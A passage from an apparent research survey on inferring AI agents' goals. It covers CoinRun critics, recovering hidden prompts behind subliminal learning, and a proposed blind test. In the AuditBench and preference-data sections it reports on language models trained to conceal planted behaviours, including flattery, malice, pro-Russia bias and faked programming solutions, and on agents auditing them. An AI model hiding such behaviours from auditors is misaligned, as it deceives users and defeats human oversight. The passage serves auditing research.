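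One could run this check on a critic by comparing an optimized state with recorded high-value frames. Coloured noise would probably fail. An image of an end wall without a coin might also differ somewhat from every recorded frame, but the critic's early layers should still respond to the wall as they do to other walls.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit that better images can't remove. Suppose a person knows the inputs with the highest and lowest outputs, and both of those outputs, and must predict the output for some other input. Guessing halfway between the extremes is wrong by at most

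$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}.$$

If the person knows only that the function is a neural network, no other way of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error. The images can't even guarantee a correct prediction of whether the output will be nearer the maximum or the minimum.

Two critics can have the same maximal and minimal inputs and still value other inputs very differently. For example, the toy critic $V=0.3+a\cdot\text{coin}+b\cdot\text{wall}$ could have $(a,b)=(0.39,0.01)$ or $(0.01,0.39)$. Either way, its highest value is 0.7, when the coin and the wall are both present, and its lowest is 0.3, when both are missing. But for a coin without a wall, the first version returns 0.69 and the second 0.31. Someone who knew only the two extremes and guessed the midpoint, 0.5, would be wrong by 0.19 in both cases, close to the largest possible error of 0.2.

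This theorem applies unchanged to value networks and reward models. It concerns the worst case, so it doesn't contradict the finding that people with synthetic images were right 82% of the time. It also assumes that the person sees only the extremes. Comparing the critics' values for two images that differ only in the coin would immediately tell the two critics apart. Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualization for exploring a network but not for confirming a conclusion, and the same advice applies to maximal-value inputs.

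### Recovering a hidden prompt

A more recent search had much better results because Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) could prove that the best input was the right answer. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, they studied subliminal learning. For example, a language model receives a hidden instruction to love cats and then writes thousands of number sequences. A second model that trains on those numbers can start to prefer cats, although the numbers look random to a person.

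Hu and colleagues searched for the instruction $s$ that made the recorded answers most likely. Write $s^{*}$ for the real instruction, $x$ for a question and $p(\cdot\mid x,s)$ for the model's probabilities over answers. The average loss to minimize is

$$L(s)=\text{constant}+\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot\mid x,s^{*})\,\Vert\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The KL term measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. It is never negative and equals zero when $s=s^{*}$, so no instruction can fit better than the real one. The proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered data, but it gives this search a guarantee that maximizing a critic's output lacks. The loss depends on how well an input explains thousands of answers, so a quirk that affects one output isn't enough to make it low.

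Their method, SALVE, first optimizes a soft prompt, the list of numbers that can stand in for words. It then asks the model to write out its instructions, sentence by sentence, and keeps the versions that fit the data best. Hu and colleagues ran each method five times for each of four animals:

| Instruction found by | Loss | Runs that named the animal | Model names the animal as its favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
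| (The real instruction) | 0.410 | | 98% |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| LARGO, an earlier method that also uses soft prompts | 0.445 | 17 of 20 | 80% |
| GBDA, which optimizes a mixture of tokens | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| GCG, which swaps tokens | 0.470 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| OPRO, in which a language model proposes instructions | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| (No instruction) | 0.523 | | 4% |

GBDA's results were gibberish, yet they closed 63% of the gap in loss between no instruction and the real instruction. SALVE did modestly better, at 76%, but only its instructions reliably named the animal and made the model prefer it. As with images, a good score doesn't guarantee a readable or correct answer. Restricting the search to fluent text helped only when the model itself put the soft prompt into words.

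Hu and colleagues repeated the search with four open-weight models. SALVE reliably recovered the animal for all of them, but training on the numbers hardly changed the preferences of the two Llama models. They did pick up the preference after small changes to the training, such as adding 16 tokens to the instructions. The search had found a disposition that was present in the data but not necessarily in the trained model, so using the result to describe the Llama models' own preferences would have raised a false alarm.

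The researchers selected ordinary preference data that secretly encouraged flattery or malice, ran SALVE on it with five models, and had another language model guess the hidden trait from the recovered text. For almost every model, at least one of three searches led to high scores. To measure one kind of false alarm, they also tested randomly chosen data, which gave scores near zero. The scores count only guesses that match the planted trait, so they wouldn't rise if a recovered text suggested some other, nonexistent trait. One text about flattery also contained an irrelevant warning about carbohydrates.

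A CoinRun critic can't describe a soft prompt in words, so the method doesn't transfer directly, but its way of scoring candidates does. One could list many possible goals, such as "reach the wall" and "touch the coin", and check which best predicts a large number of the agent's recorded choices. On ordinary levels, though, those two goals would predict the same choices.

### Language models that hide a behaviour

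Other researchers have planted behaviours in finished models and asked auditors to find them. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and others, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting the reward. But a team that knows the answer can't repeat the test. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent. They built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to disclose these behaviours. The behaviours included flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems.

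The agent could chat with each model and use one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them was right. These are the average success rates for some of the tools:

| Additional tool | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many varied conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
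| Many varied openings that the model must use for its reply | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's inner activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In the three most successful tools, a second language model wrote the varied inputs. When the agent had to write them itself, the same techniques worked no better than chatting. Tools that read or changed a model's internal activity raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on the hardest ones.

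None of these tools searched for a highest-scoring input, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether such a search would have worked. It does show that an agent can have good evidence and still miss the behavior. In a model that faked programming solutions, a sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for fake solutions. Someone looking at a clear image of a CoinRun wall could likewise fail to infer the right goal.

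Allowing ten guesses also hides false alarms, because wrong guesses weren't penalized and every model had something to find. False alarms evidently did occur, since models that the researchers had adjusted to be more honest often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them.

### Naming the goal of a Ms. Pac-Man agent

The study closest to the question of this topic used game-playing agents with known rewards. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four agents on Ms. Pac-Man. They rewarded one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving and one for dying quickly. They then showed 100 people an explanation of an agent's behaviour and asked which goal it had. Guessing would give 25%:

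| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Description of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map of what affected its next action | 22.5% |

The description of expected rewards worked mainly for the agent whose goal was to die, because only that agent had negative rewards. For the other three goals, people did little better than guessing. A critic's output would probably have the same problem.

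With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. People were also generally overconfident, and how well they thought they understood an explanation was unrelated to how often they were right. A researcher's feeling that an optimized image makes sense is therefore weak evidence.

In other studies, people viewed synthesized game frames. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards and used a generator to change a frame as little as possible while making the agent choose a different action. If an agent avoids a pill until the generator removes a nearby ghost, for example, the ghost was probably the reason. These images helped people analyse the agents' strategies better than images from an earlier method, introduced in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative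 Deep Learning* (2021). The earlier method had helped people tell a normal Space Invaders agent from one that couldn't see a certain object.

Both studies suggest that people can learn something about an agent from artificial frames. But the frames came in pairs that differed in a few details, and this pairing avoids much of the ambiguity of a single maximal-value input.

### A blind test for CoinRun and the mazes

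Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which researchers synthesize maximal-value states for agents with known wrong goals, then ask people who don't know the goals to name them. Suitable agents already exist or would take little compute to train. One could use CoinRun agents trained with the coin at the end of the level and others trained with it in random places, then do the same for cheese in the maze. Agents that seek yellow lines would add cases where the goal depends on the random seed.

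The researchers would first have to use each agent's behaviour to find out what it pursues. For CoinRun they would need two answers per agent, one for the critic and one for the actor. An image of a bare end wall would be correct for the critic that Langosco and colleagues studied, but not for the actor, which ran through the wall.

All the optimized states for a game should come from one generator, trained on levels with the objects moved around. Any difference between two agents' images would then come from the agents or from chance in the search. Separate groups of readers would see different material:

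| What readers see | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Optimized states | Tests the method itself |
| Random samples from the same generator | Shows whether the search adds anything |
| The highest-valued frames among those used to train the generator | Shows whether synthesis beats picking real frames |
| Videos of ordinary levels | Shows whether the critic reveals more than watching the agent |
| Videos of levels with the objects moved | Shows how well readers do when someone has already guessed what to move |

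Video was the best explanation in Ms. Pac-Man, but videos of ordinary CoinRun levels should lead almost everyone to say that the agent is pursuing the coin. Viewers would raise few false alarms about agents that do pursue coins, but they would also miss almost all the agents that don't. Videos with the coin moved should make the wrong goal obvious. The most interesting comparison may be between synthesized images and real frames. Once the coin has moved, a frame of a wall without a coin could already be among the highest-valued frames, which would make synthesizing images unnecessary.

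Readers should describe the goal in their own words before they see a list of options, and the list should include "can't tell". The coin and the cheese should also be replaced with unfamiliar shapes, and the agents trained on those. People expect a game character to want coins and a mouse to want cheese, and Towers and colleagues suspect that their participants preferred to believe in sensible goals such as survival. Unfamiliar shapes would remove this hint. They would also allow language models to serve as readers, because models that recognized CoinRun might repeat descriptions of it from their training data.

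The number of agents matters more than the number of readers, because readers who look at the same misleading image will make the same mistake. With a hit rate of 80%, the uncertainty would be about 18 percentage points in either direction for 20 agents of one kind, and about 8 for 100. Training 100 agents would take only about 67 hours on one GPU in the small mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, where each agent takes 40 minutes.
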